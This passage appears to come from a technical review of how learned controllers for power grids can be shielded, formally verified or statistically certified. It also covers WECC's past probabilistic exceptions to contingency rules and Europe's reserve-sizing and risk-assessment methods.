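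*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tests a simpler shield that looks one step ahead and checks only line loadings, without simulating further failures. In the implementation, the agent could disconnect one line or do nothing. If a disconnection would push any line above 98 per cent of its rating, the shield blocked it and the agent did nothing. The hierarchical agent adds a policy that chooses broader goals for the network's layout. All training used a 14-node grid.

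| Grid and controller | Average steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak loading, as a share of rating | Average vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes, after a line outage: plain agent | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14 nodes, after a line outage: shielded agent | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14 nodes, after a line outage: hierarchical agent with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid: plain agent | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
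| Larger grid: shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger grid: hierarchical agent without shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid: hierarchical agent with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the small grid, the shield more than tripled the time the agent survived after an outage. The paper calls the shield's limits "hard invariants", but peak loading averaged 1.14 when the shield was supposed to keep it below 0.98. This is probably because the outage itself caused overloads, which remain when the shield replaces an action with "do nothing".

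On the larger grid, the plain agent did about as well as the full system, so that experiment gives little support for either the hierarchy or the shield. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of this grid. It mentions 118 nodes in one place and 59 lines in another, but connecting 118 nodes takes at least 117 lines.

### When no safe action exists

A shield that looks one step ahead can approve actions that lead to a state with no safe action. Suppose growing demand adds 10 MW to the flow on the three lines at each step, and redispatch can remove only 4 MW per step. At 189 MW, the shield approves the best available action because the next flow, 195 MW, is within the limit. One step later, every action leads to at least 201 MW, which is over the limit. To prevent this, the controller needed to start redispatch earlier or have a faster remedy ready.

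Looking several steps ahead reduces this danger. A stronger solution is to identify a set of states from which some fallback always keeps the grid within its limits, and to reject any action that would take the grid outside that set. The guarantee then depends on the fallback and the shield, so it holds even if the policy is unpredictable. The fallback might be a stored plan to disconnect customers, where the rules allow it.

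Albustami and colleagues give a quick way to test whether a barrier filter has any safe command left. The program calculates which command, among those the equipment can carry out, does the most to satisfy the filter's inequality. If even that command fails, no safe command exists for that limit. The test covers one limit at a time, so two limits can each pass and still require opposite commands. But a failed test could trigger an alarm or the fallback before the grid reaches the limit.

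### Whether a proof settles compliance

A proof holds only for the model, inputs and limits its author wrote down, and any of these can differ from the grid or from what the rule requires.

If engineers know how wrong a model might be, they can include the error in the proof. To cover the hot day that cut each line's rating to 90 MW, they could limit the total flow to 180 MW, but that would leave 20 MW of capacity idle on a cool day. Tightening the bounds made Giraud and colleagues' network less accurate. On the 793-node grid, the average match between the network's solution and the actual demand at each node fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent. An operator may reasonably reject a controller that is provably safe but performs worse than the program it replaces.

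The range of inputs is just as important. A record peak at 103 per cent of nominal load would fall outside the proofs by Giraud and colleagues. A range can also be too wide. Albustami and colleagues first described disturbances by how fast the load could change, but this allowed swings of about 4,000 times the normal load. They narrowed the range to the forecast error of 1 per cent to get a meaningful result. Because the range is explicit, a simple monitor can detect when measurements leave it and switch to a conventional controller. This gives some protection against distribution shift, at least for quantities the monitor can measure.

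The limits in the proof must also match those in the rule. To show compliance with TPL-001, a developer would need proofs for all the relevant limits and contingencies, or conventional studies for any the proofs don't cover.

Supporters of these methods can fairly reply that existing engineering studies depend on models too. A simulation of a line outage is only as good as its line data, load forecast and generator models. Albustami and colleagues add that engineers usually validate controllers by simulating a handful of scenarios, while a proof covers every state in a defined set. It would be inconsistent to reject a proof just because it relies on a model but accept a few simulations that rely on the same one.

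The reply works only if the proof uses the same model as the planners. Planners' models include detailed generators, voltage controls and protection, and NERC requires owners to compare them with measurements. Proofs often require a simpler model. *Closing the Loop* (2022) describes a dynamic model of a planned North Sea wind hub that was too complex for worst-case guarantees. Albustami and colleagues use equations closer to those in planning software, but omit the limiters and deadbands of real equipment. They leave inverters and protection to future work. At Odessa, protection inside inverters caused much of the lost generation.

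A proof that covered the single failures in TPL-001 on a validated planning model would be better evidence than the simulations planners rely on now. Until such proofs are possible for large grids, a developer could prove properties of the part of the controller that is simple enough and simulate the rest. For example, a verifier could show that a policy never requests more than 10 MW of redispatch in one step, and planners could then simulate the largest permitted changes without predicting which one the policy would choose.

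## Statistical certificates and what they can promise

When a proof isn't feasible, a developer can test a controller on random cases and calculate how often it might still fail. The calculation is simplest when the controller passes every test.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose that a controller breaks a limit in a share R of all cases, and that a developer tests it on n independent cases from the conditions it will meet in service. It passes one test with probability 1 − R and all n with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. If R is above the budget α, that probability is below (1 − α)ⁿ. The developer can therefore exclude a rate above α with confidence 1 − δ once (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means

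n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2.3026 / 0.01005 = 229.1, so the developer needs 230 tests without a violation.

| Budget α | Tests at 90 per cent confidence | At 95 per cent | At 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.00001 | 230,258 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

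Raising confidence from 90 to 99 per cent only doubles the number of tests, but making the permitted violation rate ten times smaller requires about ten times as many. The last row corresponds to roughly one bad decision a year for a controller that acts every five minutes. Demonstrating that rate at 95 per cent confidence would take nearly three years of operation without a violation. A simulator on one computer would need about 11 days to run a full N-1 sweep of Manoharan's 300-node grid for every decision in that period.

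Certifying α = 0.01 at 90 per cent confidence requires 230 tests if there are no violations, 388 if there is one, and 531 if there are two. A developer who retrains the controller after a failure also needs fresh test cases, because the old ones have influenced the new policy.

### Clopper-Pearson limits, conformal prediction and the scenario approach

The Clopper-Pearson limit extends the calculation to tests with failures. For k violations in n tests, it is the highest violation rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer violations is at least δ. *Decision-Gated Surrogate-Assisted Stochastic Optimization with Independent High-Fidelity Certification for Photovoltaic Hosting-Capacity Planning* (2026) applies it to plans for adding solar panels to a grid. A plan must be safe in at least 90 per cent of scenarios, with 95 per cent confidence, and a scenario counts as safe only if the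 grid meets every limit at once. With 500 fresh scenarios, a plan could fail in as many as 38 and still receive its certificate.

Conformal prediction adds a margin to a program's predictions. Suppose a program predicts the flow on a line after a failure, and an engineer compares 99 earlier predictions with full power-flow checks. If the 90th smallest underestimate is 4 MW, the engineer adds 4 MW to the next prediction, and the true flow will be at or below the adjusted prediction with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

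That 90 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 cases the engineer might have drawn. About 6 per cent of such sets would give a margin that works less than 85 per cent of the time. Guaranteeing coverage for one particular set takes more data. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, needed 72,347 cases to keep coverage within half a percentage point of 95 per cent, with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of falling outside that range.

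In the scenario approach, an engineer samples many scenarios and chooses settings that work in all of them. More settings require more scenarios, because they make it easier to fit the sample by luck. For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, one setting needs 230 scenarios and ten settings need about 1,420.

The standard theorem also requires a convex problem, in which any blend of two acceptable choices is acceptable. Choosing a neural network's weights is not generally a convex problem. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore trains a controller and its safety certificate by ordinary methods first, then adjusts some of the parameters with a linear program, which is convex. With high confidence, the certificate's conditions hold everywhere except in a small region of states. But the stated probability of reaching the goal safely requires them to hold in that region too, which the samples cannot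 establish.

In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) derived known guarantees of each method from the other. Clopper-Pearson limits and the scenario approach assume that test cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Basic conformal prediction makes the slightly weaker assumption that the new case could equally well have appeared anywhere among the test cases. A July heatwave violates both assumptions if all the test cases came from winter.

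### When the new policy changes the data

A learned controller can break this assumption by acting differently from its predecessor. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an engineer who uses conformal prediction to choose among policies loses the guarantee, because the choice depends on the same data as the guarantee. Picking the boldest policy that looks safe favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate.

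Their remedy is to reweight records from an older policy that is known to be safe. If the old policy shifted 10 MW in 10 per cent of similar situations and the new one would do so in 30 per cent, each recorded shift counts three times. The method also caps this ratio, which keeps the new policy close to the old one.

The remedy needs a safe reference policy, the exact probability of each action under both policies, and an environment that does not change. Control-room staff can supply a safe record, but nobody knows how likely they were to choose each action. If they never let the flow on the three lines exceed 200 MW, their record also has no data to reweight for a policy that does. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, the choice of training data and the design of biological molecules, none of which resembles control-room work.

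### Audited screening, step by step

Each time the controller proposes a grid state, Manoharan samples outages on that state, so the method needs no historical data.

1. A fast linear calculation gives every outage a score, which is the worst overload it predicts.
2. The program picks outages at random, ignoring their scores, and runs a full power-flow check on each. This sample is the audit, and in the single-state tests it covers at least 20 per cent of the list.
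3. The program tries cut-offs for the score, starting with the strictest. For each one, it counts the overloads among audited outages at or below the cut-off and calculates the Clopper-Pearson limit. It accepts the cut-off if the limit is at most α, and stops at the first one that fails.
4. It runs a full check on every outage above the last accepted cut-off.
5. It skips the remaining outages, apart from those the audit has already covered.

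In the main experiments α is 0.15 and δ is 0.1. The program considers eight audit sizes and uses the cheapest, so it divides δ by eight and tests each cut-off at 0.0125, or 1.25 per cent. If 30 audited outages lie below a cut-off and none causes an overload, the program accepts the cut-off, because that result would have a probability of only 0.8 per cent if 15 per cent of the outages below it were unsafe. If a later cut-off has 36 audited outages below it and one causes an overload, the program stops, because the probability of seeing at most one overload at the same unsafe rate is 2.1 per cent, which is above the 1.25 per cent threshold.

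The sequence as written would stop immediately, because the lowest score usually belongs to a single outage. A working version has to start at a higher cut-off, and the proof still holds if that starting point depends only on the scores.

By the theorem, the share of unsafe outages at or below the chosen cut-off is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof treats the grid state and its outages as fixed, so only the choice of audit sample is random. The program makes a mistake only if it accepts the first cut-off it tests whose true rate exceeds α, and a single test does that with probability at most δ. The proof needs no assumption about the weather, the controller or the accuracy of the scores. If the scores are poor, the program accepts fewer outages and runs more full checks.

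The theorem covers the whole group of outages, including the audited ones, but the operator cares about the outages that nobody checked. If the audit covered a share f of the group, the rate among the rest is at most α/(1 − f), which is 6.25 per cent for α = 0.05 and f = 0.2.

### Results on three networks

Manoharan tested the method on public models with 118, 300 and 1,354 nodes, the largest based on the European grid. The last three columns give the share of outages that needed a full check.

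| Nodes | Outages on the list | Unsafe overall | Unsafe among those skipped, α = 0.15 | Full checks, α = 0.15 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 173 | 63% | 1.2% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 268 | 4% | 0.5% | 25% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,354 | 1,749 | 34% | 0.3% | 47% | 53% | 76% |

The paper gives both 23 and 47 per cent for the largest network at α = 0.15, but only the 47 per cent, which is in the table, fits its overall claim of 29 to 75 per cent fewer checks. On the 300-node grid, the time for one grid state fell from about 3 seconds to 0.8.

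The savings disappear as α decreases because the sample-size formula then requires more clean audited outages. With δ divided by eight, it requires 86 at α = 0.05, but the 118-node network has only about 64 safe outages. At α = 0.01 it requires 437, which is more than the whole outage list for the 300-node grid.

Manoharan also checked how often the rate among skipped outages exceeded α, using groups of about a thousand outages. The theorem allows this in 10 per cent of groups. It happened in 5.8 per cent of groups on the smallest network and in none on the other two.

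Simpler screens did much worse on the 1,354-node network after a change in operating conditions. A plain linear screen ran full checks on 1 per cent of the outages, and 33.5 per cent of those it skipped were unsafe. Adding a 10 per cent safety margin made no difference. In the stressed cases, the linear calculation predicted no overload for 97 per cent of the outages, although all of them caused one. With a cut-off calibrated on historical data, 67.1 per cent of the skipped outages were unsafe, compared with 1.1 per cent for the audited method. The plain and calibrated screens both skipped at least 99 per cent of the list, so their different rates must come from different cases and do not show which screen is worse.

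The experiments did not include a trained controller. The closest test used the cost-minimising program described in the background section, which pushed the calibrated screen slightly over its budget. The audited method kept the rate at 4.3 per cent, but it had to check 84 per cent of the outages. It might have to check a similar share with a learned controller that runs the grid close to its limits.

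The certificate covers only thermal limits. Manoharan excluded outages for which the power-flow program found no solution, about 5 per cent of the list on the 300-node grid, because they generally split the network. But a missing solution can also indicate voltage collapse. When Manoharan counted all these cases as unsafe on that grid, the method still stayed within its budget.

### Thirteen unsafe outages

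A certificate with α = 0.05 for 268 skippable outages can hold even if 13 of them are unsafe, and any one of those 13 would break the N-1 rule.

On a finite list, an operator can close this part of the gap by choosing a small enough α. Any α below 1/268, or 0.37 per cent, allows no unsafe outages. But the sample must then be large enough to find a single unsafe outage among 268. If the operator checks m outages at random, the chance of missing the unsafe one is (268 − m)/268. For 90 per cent confidence this must be at most 0.1, so m must be at least 242. Those checks take about 2.9 seconds and the complete sweep takes 3.2, so the operator would save about 0.3 seconds and leave 26 outages unchecked.

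The remaining gap is δ. Suppose an operator makes an assessment every half hour and a single outage is unsafe in 5 per cent of them, or 876 a year. Checking 242 outages each time would miss the unsafe one about 85 times a year.

The fast linear screen that many operators now use has no stated error rate, and Manoharan's results show that it can fail badly. Replacing it with an audited screen could make a control room safer, even though neither screen verifies every outage.

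### Rates over outages, hours and policies

The same rate over outages can correspond to very different amounts of time in breach of the N-1 rule. Suppose that, over a year, 0.37 per cent of all combinations of an hour and an outage are unsafe on the 300-node grid. If the same outage is unsafe in every hour, the grid breaks the rule all year. If all 268 outages are unsafe in the same 33 hours, the grid complies for the other 8,727. If the unsafe combinations fall at random, it breaks the rule in about 63 per cent of hours.

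A certificate about operating hours must therefore treat the whole sweep of outages for each hour as one test, which fails if any outage causes a violation. It also needs independent hours, which are hard to find because one heatwave can affect a hundred in a row. If a developer treats a year without violations as 8,760 independent tests, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit is about three bad hours a year. If weather and demand are so persistent that only the 52 weeks are independent, the limit rises to about three bad weeks a year.

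Manoharan's certificate applies to one grid state at a time. With δ = 0.1, it could be wrong for as many as 10,512 of the 105,120 five-minute steps in a year. To cover the whole year with 90 per cent confidence, the operator can divide δ by the number of steps. At α = 0.15, each step then needs at least 99 clean audited outages instead of 27.

A certificate can also cover the training process. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies, tests each on 299 fresh cases and installs one that passes every test. If every policy's true violation rate were just over 1 per cent, each would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be 64 per cent. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this, but each policy then needs 597 tests.

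In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) trained policies for a battery on a 14-node grid. Each policy had to keep accumulated overload from exceeding a threshold in more than 15 per cent of its runs. They proved that, with high probability over the training data, the method returns a policy that meets this limit. With 5,000 samples for every combination of state and action, all 60 training trials produced the best permitted policy, but a real grid has far too many states to sample in this way.

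For larger problems, Lu and Yi give another algorithm that tests the finished policy on fresh runs and returns "unresolved" if the result is not good enough. An owner needs this kind of evidence about the installed policy. If 59 separately trained policies all turned out to be safe, the owner could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the training process produces an unsafe policy at most 5 per cent of the time. But the owner has only one installed policy, and retraining replaces it with a new one.

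### Searching for rare failures

Supporters of statistical evidence can object that testers don't have to wait for rare failures to happen by chance. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a trained robot policy that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Ordinary testing needs about 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce a hundred. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often and giving each failure a smaller weight. If storms occur on one day in 1,000 but make up half the simulations, each storm failure counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure.

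Testing dangerous conditions more often, then weighting the results to correct for this, can bring only modest gains. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a confidence limit for these weighted tests. For a simulated drone with a true failure rate of about 1.37 per cent, a million weighted runs gave a limit of 1.38 per cent, against 1.43 per cent for ordinary tests. To certify a failure rate of 0.0001 at 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires at least 86,000 runs, however well the engineer chooses the dangerous conditions, while an ordinary test without failures requires 29,956.

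*Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (Almada, Pagnier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a brief fault on one line leads to overloads elsewhere. On a 240-node model of the western North American grid, importance sampling took a fifth as long as ordinary sampling for the most common event (probability 5.6 per cent) and about half as long for the rarest (about 0.3 per cent), at 7.9 hours instead of 15.4. But importance sampling also used far fewer simulations, and by the paper's own analysis each ordinary simulation was more informative for both events. The estimates also assume that a fault is equally likely on all 329 lines.

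A more serious danger is a failure that the search never finds. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) shows that common methods can greatly underestimate the failure rate while the usual diagnostics look normal. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with only two inputs and three separate failure regions, where an existing method missed the third region. A grid policy has many more inputs. A search might find that the policy mishandles heatwaves and concentrate on those, while missing an error that occurs only when the third line fails on a mild night.

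Arief and colleagues' method gives a conservative upper limit on the failure rate, provided that a system that fails under some conditions also fails under worse ones. Line overheating usually follows this pattern, but a neural network may not. For example, the faulty inverter in the section on grid codes tripped at 35 per cent voltage but stayed connected at 20 per cent.

### Weighting failures by their consequences

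An unweighted certificate counts each of the 13 unsafe outages equally, whether it would be harmless or black out a country. *Impact of Wind Generation on Risk-based Security Assessment of Power System* (2025) proposes supplementing deterministic assessment with a measure of risk that combines an event's probability with its impact. Suppose one outage happens once in ten years and deprives customers of 5 MWh, while another happens once in a thousand years and deprives them of 50,000 MWh. The expected loss is 0.5 MWh a year from the first and 50 MWh a year from the second.

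*Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?* (2016) develops this into an alternative to the N-1 rule that includes the probability of each event and the cost of interruptions, and separately limits the probability of severe consequences. The alternative also treats the success of corrective actions as uncertain, so the calculation could directly include a controller that works 99 per cent of the time.

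Weighting makes the result more meaningful but does not reduce the number of tests needed. If the worst failure loses 50,000 MWh, tests with no failures can show an average loss below 1 MWh per event only if they rule out a failure rate above 0.00002. This takes about 150,000 tests at 95 per cent confidence. The outage probabilities are also uncertain, and they change when a storm arrives.

Some reliability standards have used probability thresholds, but an operator cannot replace the N-1 rule with a measure of risk on its own. It can still weight outages in a more limited way without a change to the rule. Manoharan suggests always running full checks on a small set of high-impact outages. If an operator chose 40 of the 268 outages, a certificate with α = 0.05 for the other 228 would still allow 11 unsafe outages, but none would be among the 40.

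### Using the scores only to order full checks

An operator can also use the scores to decide which outages to check first, and still check all of them before accepting a proposal. Compliance then depends on the full set of checks, and a bad score only wastes time.

Stopping at the first unsafe outage saves time only on actions that fail, because an action that passes always needs all 268 checks. If 13 of the 268 outages are unsafe, checking them in random order finds the first unsafe one after about 19 checks on average, and ordering them by a good score can put an unsafe one first. Suppose a controller compares a hundred actions, of which 95 have 13 unsafe outages each and five are safe. Checking every outage for every action takes more than five minutes. Stopping at the first unsafe outage cuts the total to about 38 seconds, even in random order.

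This reply answers the objection about the 13 unsafe outages, because the operator checks every outage. It also works when the operator relies on the policy to correct an overload within half an hour of a failure. Solving the power flow seven times for each of the 268 outages takes about 23 seconds, which fits within a five-minute step. But those solutions use a single forecast of demand and wind for the half hour. The operator can repeat them for a sample of other forecasts, and a statistical certificate could then put an upper bound on how often the policy's response would fail.

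## Where reliability rules already accept probabilities

For about 14 years, transmission planners in western North America could use a failure rate to decide how well the grid had to withstand a particular failure. The rule applied to pairs of high-voltage lines that run side by side on separate towers. A fire or storm can disable both lines at once, but for some pairs this almost never happens.

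### Once in 30 years, once in 300

At the time, NERC used categories A to D instead of P0 to P7. The loss of two circuits on the same towers was in category C, which limited how severe the consequences could be. The loss of two lines on separate towers was in category D, for which planners only had to evaluate the risks. WECC, the reliability body for the West, put the loss of two neighbouring lines on separate towers in category C too. Their joint loss was not allowed to lower the voltage in another company's network by more than 30 per cent during the disturbance, or by more than 10 per cent after it.

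A review by WECC (2013) describes the exception, which let an owner move a pair of lines to category D by showing that the mean time between joint failures was more than 30 years. If losing both lines could start a cascade, the owner had to show more than 300 years, unless the effects would stay within a local network.

Suppose two of the three 100 MW lines to the city run side by side. If planners must allow for the loss of both and have no automatic scheme to reduce generation, only 100 MW can safely flow. If they must allow for the loss of only one line, the limit is 200 MW. Evidence that joint outages are rare could therefore double the transfer limit.

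The exception relaxed only WECC's additional requirement, so an adjusted pair still had to comply with NERC's standards. Beshir (2001), in *Phase I Probabilistic Based Reliability Criteria Implementation Procedure*, planned a second stage in which probabilities would also adjust NERC's minimum requirements. That stage needed NERC's recognition, and in 2013 WECC's criterion still only added to the requirements in NERC's table. However, two NERC standards on operating limits, FAC-010 and FAC-011, included the 30-year threshold as a special provision for the West.

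Single lines benefited less from the procedure. Beshir gives the example of a one-mile line with one outage in 50 years. That rate belonged in category D, but the procedure did not let a single line go below category C. Planners also could not accept any loss of customers or generators when the line failed, because it was a single failure. The grid therefore still had to survive the failure of any single line, however reliable the line was.

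### Seven steps and four approvals

WECC's board approved the application procedure in December 2004. WECC's *Seven Step Process for Performance Category Upgrade Request* (2013) set out what the owner had to do.

1. Describe the lines, including their terrain, climate, lightning protection, and fire and aircraft hazards.
2. Collect at least ten years of outage data. For newer lines, the owner added data from similar ones.
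3. Calculate the mean time between failures twice, once from all the outages and once without those that did not apply to the pair, and give a confidence interval each time.
4. List the design features that made a joint outage less likely.
5. Estimate how many hours a year a joint outage would violate the stricter requirement.
6. Simulate the joint outage and report any overloads, voltage dips, lost customers or cascades, and which companies they would affect.
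7. Put all of this in a written report.

The report went to a working group of specialists, then to WECC's reliability subcommittee, its planning committee and finally its board.

Owners had considerable freedom in step 3. They could leave out major natural disasters, earthquakes and sabotage if they justified each omission, although a disaster is one of the likelier ways to lose two neighbouring lines together. They had to state a confidence interval, but WECC set no minimum confidence level. An owner with too little data for any calculation could apply based on the design features alone, as long as the remaining risk was insignificant or other measures limited it.

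### What ten outage-free years prove

If joint outages occur at random with a mean time of M years between them, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−T/M). For 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, so a record without outages shows only that

M ≥ T / ln 20 = T / 2.996.

The sample-size formula from the previous section applies here, with years in place of tests. Ten years without a joint outage show that the mean time between failures is more than about 3.3 years. An owner would need about 90 years without a joint outage to show a mean of at least 30 years, and about 900 to show at least 300.

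Beshir's procedure was more lenient still. It generally treated one outage as statistically insignificant, since it took at least two to fail the test. A pair that exactly met the 30-year threshold would have two or more joint outages in a decade less than 5 per cent of the time, so WECC would rarely reject a good pair. But a pair that averaged one joint outage every ten years would still pass 74 per cent of the time, by having at most one in a decade. In effect, the lines were presumed reliable until the data showed otherwise, whereas a statistical certificate requires the developer to show that the violation rate is low.

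Data from similar lines could make the test stricter. In another of Beshir's examples, a pair with an existing exception from category C has had one joint outage in ten years, but comparable lines suggest a mean time between joint outages of only 20 years, so the pair goes back to category C. Pooling data from similar pairs can also supply the years of records that a single pair lacks. Nine pairs with ten years each without a joint outage provide 90 years, and 90 such pairs provide 900, if all of them have the same failure rate.

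WECC had only three years of reliable records for the West when it revised the criterion (WECC 2011). Neighbouring lines on separate towers had 0.111 joint outages per 100 miles a year. If those miles are measured along the shared corridor, an average pair that runs together for 100 miles would lose both lines at once about every nine years, and only pairs that share less than 30 miles would meet the 30-year threshold.

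The same records also cast doubt on the stricter requirement. Lines that did not share a corridor had a slightly higher rate of joint outages, at 0.145 per 100 miles. The drafters considered three years of records too short to draw conclusions from and kept the requirement.

### Nine adjustments and no follow-up

Between August 2001 and June 2012, WECC's board moved nine pairs from category C to D. Three of them are listed in the record with a mean time of more than 300 years. The board also accepted the possibility of a cascade for one of these three, a pair of 500 kV lines that meet at Echo Lake in Washington State. No pair has 900 years of records, so those approvals must have relied at least partly on similar lines, design features or judgement. Another of the nine pairs included a line that was not yet built.

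Beshir had intended owners to report any outage of an adjusted pair within 90 days, and recommended a review after a single outage that led to a cascade. But the 2013 review found "no follow-up monitoring of performance" once the process was complete. WECC argued that the adjustments had done no harm. From 1994 to 2009 the West lost at least 1,000 MW of generation in each of 187 events, and none was linked to an adjusted pair.

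That is weak evidence. Only five of the nine adjustments date from before 2010, and their combined time in force by the end of 2009 was about 32 years. Even if none of the five pairs had suffered a joint outage in that time, the record would show only that a pair's mean time between joint outages was at least about 11 years, at 95 per cent confidence.

In February 2013, WECC's reliability subcommittee recommended keeping the process until a wider rewrite of the criterion was complete. In October, members voted to retire the category table and the requirements behind it when NERC's TPL-001-4 took effect, which WECC's version history dates to 17 October 2015. TPL-001 covers the joint loss of lines on the same towers but has no equivalent requirement for neighbouring lines on separate towers. Owners therefore no longer needed an exception, and the probability test ended along with the rule it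 relaxed, although WECC had not found fault with the test.

### Belgium's daily reserve calculation

Regulation 2017/1485, the EU regulation that contains Europe's N-1 rule, also sets a probabilistic requirement for the reserves that system operators use when generation and demand do not match. Under Article 157, reserves must be large enough to cover shortages at least 99 per cent of the time, judged by past records, and to cover surpluses equally often. They must also cover the largest single loss, such as the biggest power station or cable in use. The 99 per cent rule alone would allow shortages to exceed the reserve for a total of about 88 hours a year.

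Elia (2024), the Belgian system operator, uses machine learning to size its reserves for each quarter-hour of the next day.

1. The program starts with two years of quarter-hourly imbalances. Elia removes periods with large equipment failures, exceptional events or bad data.
2. An algorithm called k-means sorts these records into 15 clusters with similar conditions, using eight features such as forecast wind, solar output, demand and temperature. The program then finds the cluster that best fits the forecast for the quarter-hour in question.
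3. Separately, it finds the 3,500 past records that most resemble the forecast. It pools them with the cluster and estimates how likely each size of imbalance is.
4. It adds the risk that a power station or a cable to Great Britain fails, and takes the 99th percentile for shortages and for surpluses.
5. Elia compares each result with the largest single loss and with the level that would have covered 99 per cent of past imbalances. It uses the highest of the three figures.

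If the program calculates 900 MW for shortages, the largest single loss is 1,000 MW and the historical level is 850 MW, Elia needs 1,000 MW of reserve. If a fault in the program cut its figure to 300 MW, Elia would still need 1,000 MW. An error in the learned part can make Elia buy too much reserve, but it cannot take the total below the larger of the other two figures.

This protection has one gap. The largest single loss depends partly on whether the cable to Great Britain is importing or exporting, which another machine-learning program predicts. Elia covers both directions when the predicted flow is below 50 MW. If the program predicts a larger flow in the wrong direction, the figure for the largest loss could be too low, leaving the historical level as the only independent minimum.

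Elia also needs to know how much of the reserve must respond automatically. It trains a gradient-boosting model of 400 small decision trees to predict the 99th percentile of the need in each five-minute period. Elia then adjusts the result according to how well it has kept Belgium's grid in balance. The Belgian energy regulator, CREG, approved the method in July 2023, to start on 1 October 2024.

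The rules specify the data, the features, the number of trees and the learning rate, but not the finished model. As part of the method, Elia recalculates the 15 clusters every month from a moving two-year record. A regulator can therefore approve a training procedure and let its output change. Under PRC-012-2, however, the owner of a learned remedial action scheme would probably need a new review each time the model changed.

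This is reasonable because Elia can quickly find out whether the percentile is right, and because running out of reserve does not immediately cause a blackout. If true coverage were 97 per cent instead of 99, shortages would exceed the calculated figure in about 86 quarter-hours a month instead of 29. If reserve runs out, Elia can ask the market for more offers, start power stations outside the normal reserve process and, as a last resort, order changes in production or consumption. Neither reason applies to a controller whose rare mistake could start a cascade.

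### The European risk method due in 2027

ACER's *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019) gives European system operators until 31 December 2027 to propose a common method of probabilistic risk assessment. It already takes probability into account, though without numbers. It classes the loss of two lines on the same towers as "exceptional". Operators must add such a failure to their N-1 list if its consequences would be unacceptable, or if factors such as location, design or weather make it more likely. The loss of a single line is "ordinary", and an operator may leave it off the list only if the consequences would always be acceptable, however rare the loss is. Rarity was not a reason to exclude single lines in the West either.

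The exceptional class also includes equipment that a special protection scheme (the European term for a remedial action scheme) disconnects, and groups of generators that disconnect during a voltage dip. A "generic malfunction" is one of the factors that can put these failures on the list. If a manufacturer found a flaw in a learned policy that hundreds of plants shared, an operator could use this provision to prepare for losing those plants together until the manufacturer fixed the flaw.

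The future method would quantify such decisions. ENTSO-E's *Biennial Progress Report on Operational Probabilistic Coordinated Security Assessment and Risk Management* (2023) defines risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its impact. Suppose a failure would deprive customers of 50 MWh, costing them €10,000 per megawatt-hour, and that shifting 10 MW of generation for an hour would prevent this for €600. In a calm hour, with a failure probability of one in 100,000, the expected loss is €5, so the shift is not worth making. A storm that raises the probability to one in 500 increases the expected loss to €1,000, which is more than the shift costs.

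ENTSO-E planned to test a method from Statnett, the Norwegian system operator, for estimating hourly failure probabilities. The method starts with the average failure rate of overhead lines at each voltage and adjusts it for each line's history. It then uses curves that relate weather severity to the chance of failure to turn a forecast into a probability for each section of line. The version in the 2023 report ignored wind direction and covered only overhead lines.

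To estimate the impact, a program simulates the failure, applies any automatic actions and disconnects whatever is still beyond its limits. It repeats this until the grid settles or a cascade develops. If the grid settles, the operators estimate how much energy customers lose and what it is worth. If there is a cascade, the program assigns a very high or infinite cost. An infinite cost would make any probability above zero unacceptable, so the method would forbid cascades as strictly as a deterministic rule does, while WECC's 300-year threshold was more permissive.

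ENTSO-E's flowchart has no branch for a protection scheme that fails or makes a bad decision. Covering a learned controller that sometimes fails would require such a branch, with evidence for the controller's failure rate.

ENTSO-E intends the assessment to complement the N-1 rule, not replace it. Operators would run both, and the first results would show them how much risk they already accept. According to the 2023 report, a grid might count as secure under the new method even if some failure would cut off customers, provided that the failure was improbable enough. But nobody had decided what level of risk was acceptable, and some operators were reluctant to use probabilities at all because their national rules are deterministic.

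Missing data was another obstacle. Of the 21 operators that answered a survey in 2023, about 43 per cent recorded the weather at the time of a failure. ENTSO-E also found that too many of the reported faults had unknown causes. By April 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *85th System Operations Committee Meeting* (2025), the team was building a proof of concept and needed real network models to test it. In December 2025 ENTSO-E published its third progress report, which described advances in data collection, impact assessment and the testing of probability calculations, and still presented the approach as complementary to N-1.

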